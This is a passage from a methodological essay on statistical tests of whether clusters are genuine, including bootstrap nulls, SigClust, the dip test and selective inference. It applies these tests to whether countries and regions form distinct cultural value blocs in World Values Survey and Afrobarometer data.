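1. Choose a null model and estimate its parameters, such as the correlations between scores, from the real data.
2. Draw m artificial datasets of the same size from the model.
3. Analyze each of them exactly as the real data, with the same centering, distance, clustering method and number of groups.
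4. Compute the index for each artificial dataset.
5. Count the artificial datasets whose index is at least as good as the real one.

If that count is A, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{A+1}{m+1}$$

With 500 artificial datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. This procedure is called the parametric bootstrap because the artificial data come from a fitted model. The ordinary bootstrap cannot replace it, because resampling the real data preserves any clusters in them.

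An analyst who tests several numbers of groups (K) and reports only the lowest p-value overstates the evidence. Hennig and Lin average the p-values over all K and compare this average with the averages for the artificial datasets. To choose K, they take the real data's index at each K, subtract the mean index of the artificial datasets, and divide by the standard deviation of the artificial datasets' indexes. They choose the K with the highest result.

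A high p-value means that a model without clusters can produce an index as good as the one from the real data, so the index is not evidence of clusters, even if the model is crude. A low p-value rules out only that model with those parameters, and another model without clusters may still fit the data.

### SigClust and the single normal distribution

The statistician Yufeng Liu and three coauthors introduced SigClust in 2008 for data with many variables and few units. Its statistic is the two-means cluster index, the share of the total spread that remains within the groups after k-means divides the data in two:

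$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{W}{T}\quad\text{with } K=2$$

The null hypothesis is that the data come from a single normal distribution, whose variances and correlations are estimated from the data. Huang and colleagues explain that shifting or rotating the data leaves the index unchanged, so the simulation needs only the variances along the principal components. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose index is at least as low as the real data's. Correlation alone doesn't lead the test to reject the null hypothesis, because the artificial data are stretched in the same way.

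The error rate depends on how well the analyst can estimate those variances. This is easy with ten value scores and thousands of people, but hard with several hundred answers from a hundred language models. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets without clusters, each with 100 units and 1,000 variables, and gave one component 100 times the variance of the others. With the original way of estimating the variances, the test gave false clusters in all 100 datasets at the 5% level. With their improved method, it gave none in this setting and at most 5 in 100 in any of the 31 settings they tried.

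The test can reject the null just because the data are flatter than a normal distribution. Splitting evenly spread scores in two leaves an index of 0.25, compared with 0.36 for normal scores, so about 100 evenly spread scores are usually enough for the test to reject the null. Huang and colleagues accept this as a consequence of defining a cluster as a normal distribution. SAS's *The Number of Clusters* warns of the same problem with normal nulls in general.

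A rating-scale ceiling has a similar effect. Suppose people's attachment to benevolence follows a single normal distribution, but half of them care more than the top answer can express, so they all choose it. If the scale is fine-grained below the ceiling, the best split of the recorded answers removes 74% of the variance, compared with 64% for normal data. A few hundred respondents are then enough for SigClust to reject the null, even though the underlying attitudes form a single hump. Skew without a ceiling can matter much less. The best split of an exponential variable removes 65% of the variance, which is so close to the normal figure that only a very large survey could detect the difference.

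SigClust can also find no clusters in data that are still useful to divide. Huang and colleagues applied it to two subtypes of breast cancer, luminal A and luminal B, and got a p-value of 1. They describe the two subtypes as one stretched normal distribution with an important clinical division inside it.

### Testing each branch of a dendrogram

SigClust tests one division into two groups, but a dendrogram contains many. In *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014) extend the test to every branching point, working down from the top of the tree. At each branching point, they fit a single normal distribution to the units below it, simulate datasets from that distribution, and build a tree from each dataset with the same distance and linkage. They compare either the height of the last merge or the two-means cluster index in the real data with the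 simulated values.

Testing many branches increases the chance of a false alarm. The method therefore uses a stricter threshold for small branches:

$$\alpha_j=\alpha\,\frac{N_j-1}{N-1}$$

where N is the number of units in the tree and N_j the number below branching point j. With 60 countries and an overall level of 5%, a branch of ten countries needs a p-value below about 0.008. The method tests a branch only if it has already rejected the null for the branch above. This keeps the chance of any false division at or below the overall level, as long as the null model is right.

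Kimes and colleagues simulated 100 datasets for each of several settings with one normal cluster and 1,000 variables, and found no false positives at the top of the tree. They also simulated three groups of 50 units arranged in a line in two dimensions. When neighboring means were three standard deviations apart, the version of the test based on the cluster index found three groups in 29 of 100 datasets, and the version based on merge height found them in none. When neighboring means were four standard deviations apart, the counts were 87 and 6.

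Unlike the branch values of pvclust, which measure only stability, the test by Kimes and colleagues will rarely find a branch significant if it cuts a normal cloud in two, however stable the branch is. If the cloud has another shape, the test can wrongly report clusters. In *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, Helgeson and Bair (2016) simulated 50 datasets without clusters, each with 500 units and 75 variables, of which 50 were evenly spread and the rest normal. The test reported clusters in 46 of the datasets.

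### Null models with a single peak

Helgeson and Bair proposed a null distribution that must have a single peak but need not be normal. They smooth the distribution of each variable just enough to leave one peak and draw artificial scores from the result. They then transform the scores to match the correlations between variables in the real data. The test statistic is again the two-means cluster index.

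The table shows how many of 100 artificial datasets each method classified as clustered at the 5% level. The permutation method, by Amy Kapp and Robert Tibshirani, ignores correlations between variables. The peak test, by Ahmed and Walther, fits a curve through the data and tests whether the data have more than one peak along it.

| Artificial data | SigClust, sample covariance | Single-peak null | Permutation method | Peak test along a curve |
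|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clusters, normal, uncorrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| No clusters, normal, some variables correlated | 0 | 0 | 98 | 27 |
| No clusters, heavy tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 84 |
| No clusters, surface of a sphere | 41 | 7 | 1 | 98 |
| Two clusters, normal | 100 | 100 | 14 | 99 |
| Two clusters, heavy tails | 69 | 97 | 9 | 83 |

The single-peak null did well here, but in the harder example with 50 evenly spread variables, it still gave false clusters in 12 of 50 datasets, where chance would give two or three. Many distributions have one peak, and a test that is safe for all of them would have to use the one most likely to cause a false alarm. According to *DRtool* (2025), finding that distribution is intractable, so every practical test relies on a further assumption.

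Helgeson and Bair also warn against using their method on yes-or-no or categorical variables, which naturally have several peaks. Scores with a ceiling are a problem too, because the artificial scores don't have the same ceiling. The smoothing spreads out the pile of top answers, and restoring the correlations mixes the variables.

For a single variable, the standard test is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. Its statistic is

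$$D=\min_{G}\ \max_{x}\ \lvert F(x)-G(x)\rvert$$

where F(x) is the share of units scoring x or less, and G ranges over the corresponding curves for all distributions with one peak. D is therefore the smallest error possible when describing the data by a single peak. The p-value usually comes from evenly spread data, which are a borderline case because any dent in the middle would create two peaks. The false positive rate is thus about 5% for evenly spread scores and well below that for normal scores in large samples.

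The dip test assumes that scores are continuous, but rating scales produce discrete scores. If respondents use all seven points of a scale equally often, the cumulative distribution F rises in seven steps of 1/7, and the dip statistic D is at least 1/14, or about 0.07. With a few hundred respondents, a D this large is enough to reject a single peak, even though the peaks are only the seven answer options. Adding a small random amount to each answer spreads the answers over their intervals and removes most of this effect.

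The analyst also has to choose a direction along which to run the dip test. Suppose two equal normal groups are five standard deviations apart, with the difference spread equally over ten uncorrelated values. The groups barely overlap, but they differ by only 1.6 standard deviations on each value, so every value has a single peak. The analyst could instead test the scores along the line between the two group means that k-means found. But the split looks best along that line, so the p-value will be too low unless the analyst reruns k-means to find a new line in every artificial dataset.

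### Null models built for particular data

Hennig and Lin recommend building a new null model for each application, which requires the analyst to decide which features of the data don't count as clustering. Their first example uses 17,430 people from the 2007 US Survey of Consumer Finances, described by savings, income, education, occupation and four other variables. They wanted to see whether society falls into distinct strata or whether any division of it is artificial.

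The null model draws scores from a single normal distribution with correlations estimated from the survey, then converts them so that education, occupation and the other categorical variables have the same frequencies as in the survey. Savings and income each get a smooth distribution with one peak, plus the same number of people with none as in the survey. Hennig and Lin decided not to count the 7,434 people without savings as a cluster, because many people would spend everything even in a classless society.

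They divided the people into two to ten groups and used the average silhouette as the index. Over all numbers of groups, the real data had better silhouettes than any of the 500 artificial datasets (p = 0.002). The usual rule would choose two groups, which had the highest silhouette, but that value was not significantly better than in the artificial data. After they adjusted for the null, eight groups were best and three were almost as good. In an earlier analysis that gave savings and income normal distributions, the evidence for clusters looked somewhat stronger.

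Their second example uses records of daily methadone doses for 314 patients over 180 days. In the null model, each dose depends on the previous day's dose and on whether a new prescription was due. With a clustering method similar to k-means and two groups, prediction strength exceeded the usual threshold of 0.8, but it often did so in the artificial data as well. The overall p-value was 0.475, and two hierarchical methods gave even less evidence of clusters.

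Hennig and Lin give worked examples rather than error rates because each null model is different. They expect the p-values to be somewhat too low because the simulations use only one set of estimated parameters. They recommend repeating the test with slightly different parameters and trusting a result more if the index for the real data lies clearly outside the range of the simulated values.

A null for a value survey could use the same approach, keeping the correlations between items and the frequency of each answer. Ceilings and skew would then no longer cause the test to reject the null. But the null would also reproduce any item where most answers fall at the two extremes, so the test would probably miss clusters that differ only in their answers to that item.

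### What shuffling can test

Shuffling the data is easier than building a model. One common version shuffles each variable separately across units, so that one person's score on tradition is paired with another's score on power. This keeps each variable's distribution but destroys the correlations. In the earlier example of ten value scores that correlate at 0.3, splitting the data in two removes 24% of the variance before shuffling and about 6% after. The test will reject the null in any reasonably large sample of such data, but rejection shows only that the values are related.

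Another version shuffles the entries of the distance matrix. SAS objects that this null is implausible for any real data, with or without clusters. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, but shuffled distances need not satisfy this.

A third version keeps the data and shuffles the group labels. If the labels come from the clustering algorithm, the test is invalid, because the algorithm chose the labels to make the groups compact. If they come from outside, such as world regions, the test is valid, but it measures whether the labels are associated with the scores, not whether the scores form clusters. Suppose seven countries score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the three lowest are in one region. Only one of the 35 ways to choose three countries gives an average that low, so p = 0.03. The region is associated with the scores, but the scores are evenly spaced and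 contain no clusters.

| Null | What the artificial data keep | What can cause rejection without clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable shuffled | Distribution of each variable | Any correlation |
| Algorithm's labels shuffled | The whole dataset | The algorithm's own choice of groups |
| Outside labels shuffled | The whole dataset | Any link between values and the outside grouping |
| Single normal distribution | Means, variances, correlations | Flat shape, ceilings, strong skew, related units |
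| Single peak per variable | Correlations, approximate shape | Ceilings, yes-or-no items, related units |
| Model built for the data | Whatever the analyst includes | Whatever the analyst leaves out |

### Why groups found in the data always differ

Many papers support their groups by showing that the group means differ significantly. This is circular when they formed the groups from the same data. If k-means divides 100 scores from one normal distribution near the middle, every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. The means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the t statistic is about 13. Turfah and Wen (2024), in *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion*, drew 5,000 samples of 150 scores from a normal distribution and divided each sample with Ward's linkage. The t tests gave p-values between about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰.

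Splitting the sample doesn't solve the problem. An analyst who finds the groups in one half and tests for differences in the other must still assign the people in the second half to groups. If that assignment depends on their scores, the high scorers go into the high group and the means differ again. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) confirms in simulations that this test also gives far too many false positives.

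Their solution is selective inference, which corrects a p-value for the fact that the data determined what to test. It compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led the algorithm to the same two groups. Let d be the observed distance between the two group means. Gao and colleagues imagine moving the groups closer together or farther apart along the line between their means, with everything else fixed. S is the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same groups. The corrected p-value is

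$$p=P(\phi\ge d\mid \phi\in S)$$

where φ is a distance that could arise by chance if the true means were equal. In one of their illustrations, d is 4 and S contains all distances of at least 2.8. If chance produced a distance of 4 once in 10,000 times and a distance of 2.8 once in 2,000 times, the ordinary p-value would be 0.0001 and the corrected one 0.2.

The correction worked well on real cells. Gao and colleagues took 600 memory T cells, all one type of immune cell, and divided them into three groups. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while the corrected values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells from each of three types instead, the corrected values were all below 10⁻²⁷. In simulations without clusters, the corrected p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be.

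Correcting the p-values lowers the test's power. Gao and colleagues divided 107 penguins from three species into five groups and tested the pairs among the four groups with more than one bird. Two pairs from different species had tiny corrected p-values, but three others had values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, even though the groups looked well separated. If the groups are barely far enough apart for the algorithm to find them, d is close to the lower end of S and the test has little power. Turfah and Wen found that a simulation-based test against a single normal distribution had more power when two groups were two to six standard deviations apart.

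Researchers often also list the values that differ significantly between their types of people, and those significance tests need the same correction. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides a correction for tests of individual variables after k-means or hierarchical clustering. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) offers three more methods.

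Even a correct p-value for a difference in means is not evidence of a gap between the groups. In the model that Gao and colleagues use, every unit has its own true mean, and the null hypothesis is that the average of these means is the same in both groups. If the seven evenly spaced scores from the k-means example are people's true positions, the two group averages differ, so the null hypothesis is false and a powerful test should reject it.

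The result therefore depends on what the analyst counts as noise. If the noise term includes all variation between people, data from a single normal distribution will rarely produce a significant difference. If it includes only sampling error in country averages, which can be as small as 0.03 standard deviations, almost any division of a continuum of countries can be significant.

### Units that are not independent

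Most of these tests assume that the units are independent draws from a population. Countries aren't independent, because neighbors share languages, religions and history. Language models aren't either, because many are versions of the same base model or were trained on another model's outputs. Related units form tight groups that independent artificial units don't, so a test can reject the null just because some units are related.

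The number of units can also be misleading. Suppose a study has 40 language models, five from each of eight families, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9. An average over the 40 models is then only about as precise as an average over nine independent ones.

Correcting for such relationships is difficult. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) proves that the approach of Gao and colleagues extends to dependent units only if every pair is equally dependent. Countries and language models don't meet this condition. Norway, for example, is more closely related to Sweden than to Peru.

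A null model can include the relationships instead. Hennig and Lin's third example is a dataset of 80 snail species on 34 Aegean islands. Each unit is a species, and its profile records where it lives. They placed the species in a four-dimensional space based on how much their ranges overlap and fitted a mixture of normal distributions. The standard criterion chose eight clusters, and a comparison with artificial data from a single normal distribution seemed to confirm that the clustering was highly significant.

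But a species on one island is likely to live on neighboring islands too. The second null therefore builds each artificial species island by island. It draws the number of islands from the observed range sizes, then picks a first island. Islands that host many species are more likely to be picked. Each later island is usually a neighbor of one already chosen, with occasional jumps to islands that aren't neighbors, at a rate estimated from the data. The p-value against this null was 0.07, and two clusters fitted better than eight. Hennig and Lin concluded there was no evidence of real clusters.

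In this example the variables, islands, depend on each other, but dependence between units calls for the same approach. For countries, an analyst could simulate values that vary smoothly over the map. For language models, the simulation could start with a profile for each base model and add small random changes for each descendant. If groups appear just as clearly in the simulated data as in the real data, they would show only that neighboring countries or related models resemble each other.

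### Gradients sampled unevenly

A survey that skips some places can find a gap in values even if values change smoothly from place to place. Suppose a value rises by one point per 1,000 kilometers along a line, and a survey covers five countries between 0 and 2,000 kilometers and five between 8,000 and 10,000. The scores run from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10, and the average silhouette is 0.87. Because the gap is real in the sample, resampling the ten countries or simulating from a normal distribution cannot show that it comes from the places the survey skipped. A suitable null would keep the countries at their actual locations, simulate a smooth gradient plus local variation, and cluster the result.

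Geneticists have had this dispute about human populations. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed the DNA of 1,056 people from 52 populations. When they divided the people into five groups, these largely matched Africa, western Eurasia including South and Central Asia, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. David Serre and Svante Pääbo objected in 2004 that the sample came from separate, often widely spaced populations. When they sampled individuals more evenly across the globe, they found gradients rather than sharp divisions.

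Rosenberg's team replied in 2005 with 993 genetic markers instead of 377. They found that the evenness of the sample had relatively little effect and that the number of markers mattered more. They also compared the genetic distance g between pairs of populations with the geographic distance d, in a model of the form

$$g=\alpha+\beta d+\gamma b$$

where b indicates whether a barrier such as an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara separates the two populations. Genetic distance increased smoothly with geographic distance, but there was also a small jump at the barriers. Gradients and clusters were therefore both present, and the clusters reflected jumps that were small compared with the overall gradient.

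Turfah and Wen analyzed 927 people from the same collection and found that some groups were better separated than others. They fitted a mixture of nine normal distributions and calculated a 14% probability of assigning a person to the wrong one. Merging the components for Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia reduced this to 2%, so most of the overlap was among those regions. The collection lacks people from many places between those it sampled, so the low overlap elsewhere doesn't show a gap in the world's population.

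Researchers can use the same equation for countries, with g as the distance between two countries' value profiles and b indicating whether they belong to different blocs. The blocs have to come from a source outside the data, such as a map of languages or religions, or the test becomes circular again. Ordinary standard errors are also invalid here because each country appears in many pairs.

Small jumps are much harder to detect in value data than in genetic data. If two populations differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 377 uncorrelated markers, they are 3.9 standard deviations apart overall and barely overlap. The same difference on each of ten uncorrelated values puts them only 0.6 standard deviations apart, too close to form distinct clusters.

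## Do countries and regions form distinct value clusters?

Researchers who map the world's cultures make two claims. The first is that regions or groups within a country have more similar values than regions or groups from different countries. The second is that countries fall into a few blocs, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America. These claims need separate evidence because either can be true without the other. For example, each country's regions could cluster tightly while the national averages were spread evenly from one extreme to the other.

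### Where the boundaries on cultural maps come from

The best-known map, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, uses WVS data and gives each country two scores. The traditional versus secular-rational score comes from answers about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and authority. The survival versus self-expression score comes from answers about economic security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust. *¿Existe Latinoamérica?* (Inglehart and Carballo, 2008) reports that the two dimensions account for 71% of the variance between countries in these ten items. The map also divides the countries into zones such as Confucian, Catholic Europe and English-speaking.

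Inglehart and his coauthors drew the boundaries of these zones by hand, using Huntington's civilizations as a guide. On the 1990 map of 43 societies, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Brazil lie close together, which Inglehart and Carballo take as evidence of a coherent Latin American culture. They reason that the idea would have been hard to defend if Brazil had been closer to Sweden or China. But they grant that one could also argue for a Hispanic zone that includes Spain and Portugal, or for a Catholic zone. East Germany sits where two zones meet, and the Confucian zone partly overlaps the ex-communist one. If the zones were distinct clusters, the analysts would have had less choice about where to draw the lines.

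The early zones also had few members. The 1990 map has a separate African zone but shows only two African societies, and two points can easily look like a compact group. The zones have changed as more countries joined the survey, and World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* has a combined African-Islamic zone instead.

The positions of the countries have changed much less. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the relative positions of countries and zones as "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s. This makes it unlikely that the positions are due to sampling error, but it doesn't show that the countries form distinct clusters, because countries on a continuum can keep their relative positions just as well.

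Schwartz also drew the boundaries of his cultural regions himself, after plotting countries in two dimensions according to their averages on seven cultural value orientations. The regions include West European, Latin American and Confucian. In GLOBE, a large international study of leadership and culture, researchers worked in the opposite order. They first sorted about 60 societies into ten clusters based on history, language, religion and earlier studies. They then ran a discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best separates predefined groups and counts how many units it assigns correctly.

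A discriminant analysis, like any test of outside labels, can show that the clusters are associated with values, but not that there are gaps between the clusters. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, also note that both projects surveyed similar people in each country. Schwartz surveyed teachers, and GLOBE surveyed mid-level managers. This matching helps to isolate differences between countries, but it limits what the averages represent because it removes most of the variation in occupation and education.

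In *Mapping world cultures*, Ronen and Shenkar (2013) computed cluster boundaries from how earlier studies of work-related attitudes had grouped countries. Each study covered at least 15 countries. The resulting map has clusters nested at three levels of similarity. To measure a cluster's cohesion, they calculated the share of studies that had separated each pair of its members, then averaged those shares. A score of 0 means that no study separated any pair. The Arab and Anglo clusters were highly cohesive, and the Confucian and Far Eastern clusters were the least cohesive.

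This procedure avoids drawing cluster boundaries by eye, and Ronen and Shenkar sensibly excluded studies that had fixed their clusters in advance. But their score measures agreement between studies, which can also arise when countries lie on a continuum. If seven countries are evenly spaced, half the studies could group the middle one with the lower three and half with the upper three, while every study kept each set of three together. The synthesis would then show two perfectly cohesive clusters and a doubtful case in the middle.

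The selection of studies could not correct for this. Ronen and Shenkar included only studies that reported clusters or country scores from which they could compute clusters. If a study found a continuum, they could therefore include it only by clustering its country scores.

### Whether regions group with their own nation

In a 2012 study described in Van Pinxteren's *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (2019), Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede tested whether regions cluster by country. They used WVS data on 299 regions in 28 countries in East and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They argued that if national culture matters, a cluster analysis given no information about borders should put regions of the same country together.

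The researchers standardized responses to 26 questions, measured the distance between regions by correlation, and clustered the regions using average linkage. In sub-Saharan Africa, they first divided the regions into seven clusters, one for each country. Where a cluster contained regions from several countries, they looked further down the dendrogram for branches that matched single countries. Of the 64 African regions, 58 (90.6%) grouped with their own country. The exceptions were three of the 13 regions of Burkina Faso and three of the nine regions of Zambia.

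The figure is high, but two choices may have raised it. Minkov and Hofstede arrived at the 26 questions by trial and error, so if they preferred questions that gave tidy national groups, part of the result comes from that preference. The sample also includes few neighbouring countries. Burkina Faso borders Ghana and Mali, but the other four countries border no country in the sample. Even if values changed smoothly across Africa, regions of the same country would usually resemble one another more than they resembled regions of a distant country.

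Van Pinxteren's main objection is that administrative regions can hide differences between the people who live in them. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, one averaging 2 on some value and the other 8. If both groups are spread evenly over two regions, each region averages 5. Even if each group makes up 60% of one region and 40% of the other, the regions average 4.4 and 5.6, so a difference of six points shrinks to 1.2. The analysis also divided some countries more finely than others. Small, homogeneous Rwanda had 12 regions, while large, diverse Ethiopia had five.

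Van Pinxteren therefore applied the same clustering method to ethnolinguistic groups, using the 2014–2015 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of attitudes to democracy and government. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country. Part of the drop from 90.6% could be due to the added countries, but the share fell by a similar amount in the five countries in both studies, from 87% of regions to 63% of ethnolinguistic groups.

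The 67.4% also needs a baseline. For each country, the score counts the largest number of its groups in any one cluster or branch, so every country adds at least one. Zambia adds one although its four groups are in four different clusters. If no two groups from the same country had shared a cluster or branch, the score would still have been 26 of 187, or 14%.

Countries varied widely around this average. All 12 groups in Liberia fell into one cluster, while Uganda's 14 were spread over nine. In ten countries every group fell into the same cluster, in five all but one or two did, and the other 11 showed considerable diversity. Four of the ten single-cluster countries (Botswana, Lesotho, Madagascar and Mauritius) are almost monolingual. Without these four, the overall figure falls to 100 of 161, or 62%.

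Some groups living on both sides of a border provide better evidence for national culture. The Makonde of Mozambique and Tanzania clustered with others from their own country, as did the Ndau of Mozambique and Zimbabwe. The Ewe of Ghana clustered with other Ghanaian groups, while the Ewe of Togo clustered with groups from both Togo and Benin.

But some of this national pattern may have little to do with values. The 32 questions include ones about the state of the country's economy and the president's performance, and people in one country are all judging the same economy and the same president. Van Pinxteren tried to select questions related to culture by keeping those that correlated above 0.3, in either direction, with at least one of three published cultural dimensions. Only 13 countries had scores on those dimensions, though, so a question unrelated to all three would have about a two-in-three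 chance of passing. Of the 43 questions tested, 32 passed, which is not many more than chance would produce.

Sampling error has the opposite effect. Some groups had as few as 50 respondents, so their averages could easily be off by 0.14 standard deviations, which is enough to move a group into another cluster when two nations are similar. Van Pinxteren did not run a bootstrap, which would have shown how many of the exceptions were due to such errors.

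### What a small share of variance between countries means

Critics of the idea of national culture often point out that most variation in values lies within countries. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's four dimensions: power distance (acceptance of inequality in power), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. They found that only 16–21% of the variance was between countries. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half the variance in power distance, far more than the 32 countries and regions did.

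Each data point in this analysis is the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. The 79–84% therefore includes differences between occupations, survey years and research methods, but averaging has removed much of the variation between individuals. Countries account for even less of the variation between individuals. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% and a reanalysis of his data that gave 1–7%.

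Such small shares are compatible with clear differences between national averages. Let ρ be the share of variance between individuals that lies between countries. If a survey has n respondents in each country, the share of the variance in the national averages that reflects true differences is

$$R=\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}$$

With ρ = 0.042 and 1,000 respondents per country, R is 98%. Averaging largely cancels out individual differences but not differences that affect the whole country.

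Suppose that differences between countries account for 20% of the variance in individuals' scores, and that scores within each country have a standard deviation of 1. The national averages then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a country one standard deviation above the world average differs by 1 point from a country one standard deviation below it. With 1,000 respondents in each country, that difference is 22 standard errors, so the averages clearly differ. Nationality would still be a poor guide to a person's values, because a random person from the lower country would outscore a random person from the higher one about 24% of the time.

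The share of variance that lies between countries also can't show whether countries form blocs. Suppose the variance within each country is 1. If half the countries average 0 and half average 1, 20% of the total variance lies between countries. The share is the same if the country averages are spread evenly over a range of about 1.7 points. Critics who cite the variation within countries have a strong case against treating a country's citizens as interchangeable, but they haven't shown that blocs don't exist.

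Taras and colleagues looked for a different kind of bloc using latent class analysis, a type of mixture model. They found no more than eight classes on any dimension, and only four for individualism. Those four ranged from poorer, more collectivist people to richer, more individualist people, with two classes in between. Taras and colleagues call the four classes distinct "cultural regions", but dividing a wealth gradient into four parts would give the same pattern.

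### Nations as centers of gravity

In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reply that culture is collective, so individual variation is the wrong thing to measure. They describe a nation as a gravitational field that draws its members toward a central tendency. In WVS data, they find that individuals' values form concentric circles around the national center. When they average individuals' values by town or region, nations account for most of the remaining variation.

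Averaging makes this result more likely but does not guarantee it. Let N be the variance between nations, T the variance between towns in the same nation, and I the variance between individuals in the same town. With n people per town, the share of variance in town averages that lies between nations is

$$\frac{N}{N+T+I/n}$$

If N, T and I are 20, 2 and 78, and each town has 50 respondents, the share is 85%. If they are 20, 20 and 60, the share falls to 49%, because averaging people within a town doesn't reduce differences between towns. The result therefore shows that towns and regions within a nation differ fairly little on average, but the groups living in them may still differ, for the reason van Pinxteren gives.

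Akaliyski and colleagues report that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain hardly any variance that nations don't already explain. Inglehart and Wayne Baker had similarly found in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* that members of different religions in the same society differed much less than societies did. Inglehart and Carballo, for example, describe even contemporary Dutch Catholics as notably Calvinist.

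These findings are compatible with the scattered groups in Uganda and Zambia. Ethnic differences can be small worldwide but large in a few countries. Also, when two nations have nearly the same average, a small difference is enough to put a group in the neighboring nation's cluster.

The gravity metaphor nevertheless suggests more separation than the evidence supports. People crowd around the center of any distribution with a single peak, and the circles around two nations can overlap almost completely. Akaliyski and colleagues also plot groups from five large countries and find distinct national clusters, but the plot omits most of the nations that might lie between them. The pattern also doesn't show that nations pull people toward a center, since residents of a country share a level of wealth and a history that could produce the same pattern.

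### Testing the zones against wealth, religion, language and distance

There is fairly good evidence that many nations form coherent value clusters. Whether these nations form larger blocs depends on how much cultural zones explain beyond gradual differences, such as those in wealth. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, give the figures needed for a rough test. The economic factors are income per person and the share of the workforce in industry, and the percentages are shares of the variance between countries.

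| Dimension | Economic factors alone | Zones alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs. secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Survival vs. self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

The zones explain 53% and 56% of the variance along the map's two axes, as their column shows. Assigning the 65 countries to eight zones at random would explain only about 11% on average, so cultural heritage is clearly associated with values. But distinct clusters should be tighter on the map than arbitrary pieces of a continuum, and the zones are looser. If countries filled a square map evenly, with no gaps, and an analyst cut it into eight equal tiles in two rows of four, the tiles would explain 94% of the variance along one side and 75% along the other.

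Adding the zones to wealth and industry raises the explained variance on the survival versus self-expression dimension by only 3 percentage points. That is about an eighth of the variance that wealth and industry leave unexplained, and random zones would explain about a ninth. On the traditional versus secular-rational dimension, the zones add 43 points, or nearly two-thirds of the unexplained variance. A wealth gradient can account for almost all of the zone differences in self-expression, but not for those in religion and authority.

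This test has a limitation that favors the gradient. Rich countries are concentrated in certain zones, and 50 points of the variance in self-expression could be attributed to either wealth or zone. Heritage may also have influenced how rich a country became, in which case controlling for wealth removes part of heritage's effect. Inglehart and Welzel divide the shared variance evenly between the two explanations, which they admit is very crude.

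The size of the jumps between zones is more informative. After controlling for economic factors and communist rule, Inglehart and Welzel find that historically Protestant European societies score about half a standard deviation higher than others on both dimensions. If a model explains 76–79% of the variance, the standard deviation of countries around its predictions is a little under 0.5. The jump is about one of these smaller standard deviations on each dimension, and about 1.5 on the two combined. The Protestant difference is real, but it is less than the two standard deviations that must separate two equal normal groups before a dip appears between them.

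Communist rule is more likely to create a gap, because most countries either never had it or had it for decades. Inglehart and Welzel find that it made societies both more secular and more focused on survival than their wealth would predict. But after 45 years under opposing systems, East and West Germany were about as similar in basic values as the United States and Canada, according to Inglehart and Carballo. The formerly communist countries also include Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian societies, so a gap between them and other countries would not match the religious zones.

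Distance and language do not explain the positions well by themselves. The Netherlands borders Belgium and shares a language with more than half of Belgians, but on the 1990 map it lies among the Nordic countries, which are also rich and historically Protestant. Ronen and Shenkar find that language, religion and geography all play a prominent but complex role. In their synthesis, the religion and language that the Spanish brought did not produce a cohesive Latin American cluster comparable to the Anglo one. This finding conflicts with the compact Latin American group on the 1990 map, though the map has only four countries from the region and the synthesis concerns attitudes to work.

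The regressions also have no term for geographic distance. Neighboring countries influence one another and tend to belong to the same zone, so some of the 43 points credited to heritage may come from proximity. Adding distance, as the genetic studies do, would help separate the effects of heritage and proximity.

Values also vary along gradients within countries. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analyzes 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia and finds that the regions differ along a dimension of individualism and collectivism much like the one that separates nations. As with nations, the differences are related to wealth. This suggests that some of the processes that spread nations out along a continuum also operate within them. The finding is compatible with national coherence, since Russian regions could still differ less from one another than from regions elsewhere.

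### The missing test of country blocs

Nobody appears to have published a bootstrap, gap-statistic or null-model test of WVS country averages, even in 2025 or 2026. The map's stability over four decades provides some of the evidence that a bootstrap of respondents would, but it doesn't show whether the blocs would remain if different countries were selected. This matters because the early surveys overrepresented rich societies. Of the 12 countries that first joined in 1999–2001, six were predominantly Islamic and three more were in sub-Saharan Africa. Empty areas on the early maps may therefore be where countries that hadn't yet been surveyed would have appeared.

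Inglehart and Welzel's model could be used to build a suitable null. An analyst would predict each country's position from its wealth, workforce and years of communist rule, but not its cultural zone. Adding random variation, correlated between neighboring countries, would turn these predictions into artificial maps. To count as distinct clusters, the real blocs would need a higher silhouette score than the artificial ones. The test should also use the original survey items, because the two dimensions leave out 29% of the variance in the ten items, and clusters could differ in that part.

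The full predictive model, which includes a constant for each zone, has already predicted new data with some success. For the 1999–2001 survey, a country's predicted and actual positions fell, on average, within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. But this accuracy could come from the gradients, the zone constants or both, so the test would have to compare versions of the model with and without the zones.

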